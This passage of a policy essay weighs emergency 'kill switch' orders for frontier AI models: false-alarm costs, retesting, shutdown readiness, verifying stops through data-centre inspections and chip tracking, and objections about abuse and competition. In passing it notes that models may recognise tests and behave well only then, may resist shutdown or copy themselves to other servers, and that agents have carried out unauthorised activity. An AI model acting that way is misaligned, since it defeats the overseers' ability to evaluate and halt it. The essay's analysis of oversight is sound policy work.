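These stops could still be worth making. If each one lasts 30 days and costs the developer $10 million a day, the mistaken stops cost $570 million a year. For that money, the authority prevents 0.9 dangerous releases, or one for every $633 million. That is worth it if the average dangerous release would do more damage than that, and SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk is higher still, at $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. But the companies that pay for the mistaken stops will reasonably want fewer of them.

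Suppose stopped models are retested, and the retest takes a week, is as accurate as the first test, and makes its mistakes independently. It would clear all but 0.19 of the 1.9 safe models stopped by mistake, and the cost of mistaken stops would fall from $570 million to about $177 million. But it would also clear some dangerous models, raising the number that get through from 0.1 a year to 0.19, or from one every ten years to about one every five.

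It is also optimistic to assume that the two tests are independent. If a model behaves well because it recognises the first test, it may recognise the second too. A retest should use different methods and different people. Someone should also find out why the first test raised the alarm, since false alarms often have a discoverable cause, such as a scorer that counts refusals as correct answers.

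Graded restrictions make it easier to act on doubtful evidence. A model that fails one test and passes the next could go to a limited group of customers under close monitoring, much as GPT-5.6 went to about 20 companies before its public release. The authority would reserve a full shutdown for cases where several kinds of evidence agree.

The share of mistaken stops also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 5 of the 20 were dangerous, the same test would make 4.5 correct stops and 1.5 mistaken ones, so only a quarter of the stops would be mistaken. As models become more capable, an alarm from the same test may deserve more trust. An emergency order has a similar advantage over a licence. A licensing agency tests every model, and most are probably safe, while an official responding to an incident is examining a model that has already done something alarming.

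### Can the developer carry out the order?

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that stopping a model is harder than it sounds, even when the developer wants it to stop. The company missed one version when it shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack, and in September an automatic stop failed.

A law needs to require developers to have working shutdown procedures in place before an emergency. Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer would have to be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce a model's computing power, disable individual abilities and shut everything down. It might also have to move services that rely on the model to a backup or an earlier version. If a hospital or bank has built its software on the model, an abrupt shutdown could cause another emergency. The developer would also have to preserve the model's weights and records so that investigators could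 learn what went wrong.

California's report would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can do this. Independent technical bodies would repeat the tests from time to time and check that a model can't resist being switched off or copy parts of itself to other servers. A capable model might recognise a test and cooperate, so the best tests would cut power and network access in ways that don't depend on the model's behaviour.

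Involving cloud providers gives the authority a second way to act. If a developer rents its computers and refuses to obey an order to stop, the provider can switch them off. This doesn't work with a developer that owns its data centres.

No order can recall published weights. According to Al Bayan, California's report concedes that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable. An authority could still order large hosting companies to stop serving the model, which would reduce its use by ordinary customers but do little about a criminal group with its own machines. A law that relies only on emergency orders gives the public almost no protection from open models.

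By contrast, a stop can work completely on models that a developer uses only internally, because one company holds all the copies. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has worked. The Kill Switch Act would let officials confirm compliance through audits, operational data, on-site inspections and forensic reviews. These would be most useful for internal models, which the bill does not cover.

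### Confirming a stop, at home and abroad

California or Washington can keep a foreign model off the local market, but neither can order a company in Beijing to stop training. Hassabis wants his rules to apply to every frontier model, wherever it was made, but TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit theirs. Only an agreement between governments could cover their training runs, and each side would want proof that the other was keeping to it.

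*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) surveys how countries could check one another's claims about AI. Most of the same methods could also show whether a company had obeyed a domestic order. Scher and Thiergart conclude that many of the ideal technical solutions aren't feasible yet, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place.

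The main methods differ a lot in what they can confirm and in how ready they are.

| Method | What it could confirm | How mature it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblowers | That staff have really stopped work | Usable now | Employees may be afraid to talk or may not know |
| Satellites and power readings | That a whole data centre has gone quiet | Usable now for large sites | Can't tell one model from another on a busy site |
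| Inspectors in the data centre | How many chips there are, and what the logs show | Usable wherever the owner or a government grants access | Secret sites; falsified logs |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | That the declared run is what the chips really did | Research stage | Says nothing about chips that nobody declared |
| Chips that report their location or workload | Where chips are, and eventually what they compute | Location checks are closer to use than workload checks | Someone may tamper with the chips; older chips lack the feature |

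Rerunning requires the developer to save copies of the model at intervals during training and keep a record of the data. An inspector picks a stretch of training at random, repeats the calculation from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the results match. The developer can't easily invent a false record that would pass this check, because it doesn't know which stretch the inspector will pick.

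To confirm that a stop has happened, inspectors also have to account for chips outside the declared run. This requires a trustworthy count of all the company's chips and a plausible explanation of what each large group is doing. A government enforcing a domestic order can send inspectors into the building, so most of this is practical now if the law allows it. Under an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, each country would have to let the other's inspectors into some of its most sensitive sites, or wait for technology that could make these checks without inspectors.

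A partial stop is harder to verify than a complete one. If a company switches off a whole data centre, a meter will show the drop in the site's electricity use. If it has to stop one model but may keep running twenty others, the building looks the same from outside, so inspectors have to examine the workloads. The least restrictive order, which is fairer to the developer, can therefore be the hardest to enforce.

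### Abuse, delay and competition

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks a federal kill switch is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The Fable 5 shutdown makes this worry somewhat more plausible. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company's first appeal would go back to the secretary of homeland security, who is a political appointee.

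A statute with published grounds and a right of appeal would restrain officials more than the secret criteria they use now, but it wouldn't remove the power they already have. As TechCentral observes of Hassabis's plan, a determined administration could ignore the new procedure and use export controls. Congress could deal with that by making the statute the only way to halt an American model on safety grounds.

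Thierer also doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop an intrusion. He is partly right, since OpenAI's own alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and officials can't stop an attack nobody has noticed. But an order could have prevented a repeat and made OpenAI look harder for the version it missed.

Reason calls the bill a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". That criticism was fair in July, but by late October OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

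Companies may also meet the government's minimum and stop there. Thierer calls this "a sort of false baseline of safety", which would replace competition to be safest. But companies weren't competing much on safety anyway. Anthropic withdrew its stricter promises because its rivals hadn't made them, and a minimum that bound every company would remove that reason for doing less.

Delay is a stronger objection to licensing than to emergency orders, since a review as long as the Food and Drug Administration's could outlast a model's commercial lead. A fixed review period, such as Hassabis's 30 days, would limit the delay, but legislators would have to decide what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Automatic approval would reward a developer that supplies its evidence late, so the review period should start only when the evidence is complete.

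Competition with China is the hardest objection to answer. Reason magazine blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry, and critics fear the same for AI. If Washington stops an American model and a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally dangerous one six months later, the American company loses its lead and the public still faces the danger. A six-month delay still helps against cyberattacks, because defenders can use the stopped model under supervision to find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool. It helps less against biological weapons, because developing vaccines and building stockpiles usually takes longer.
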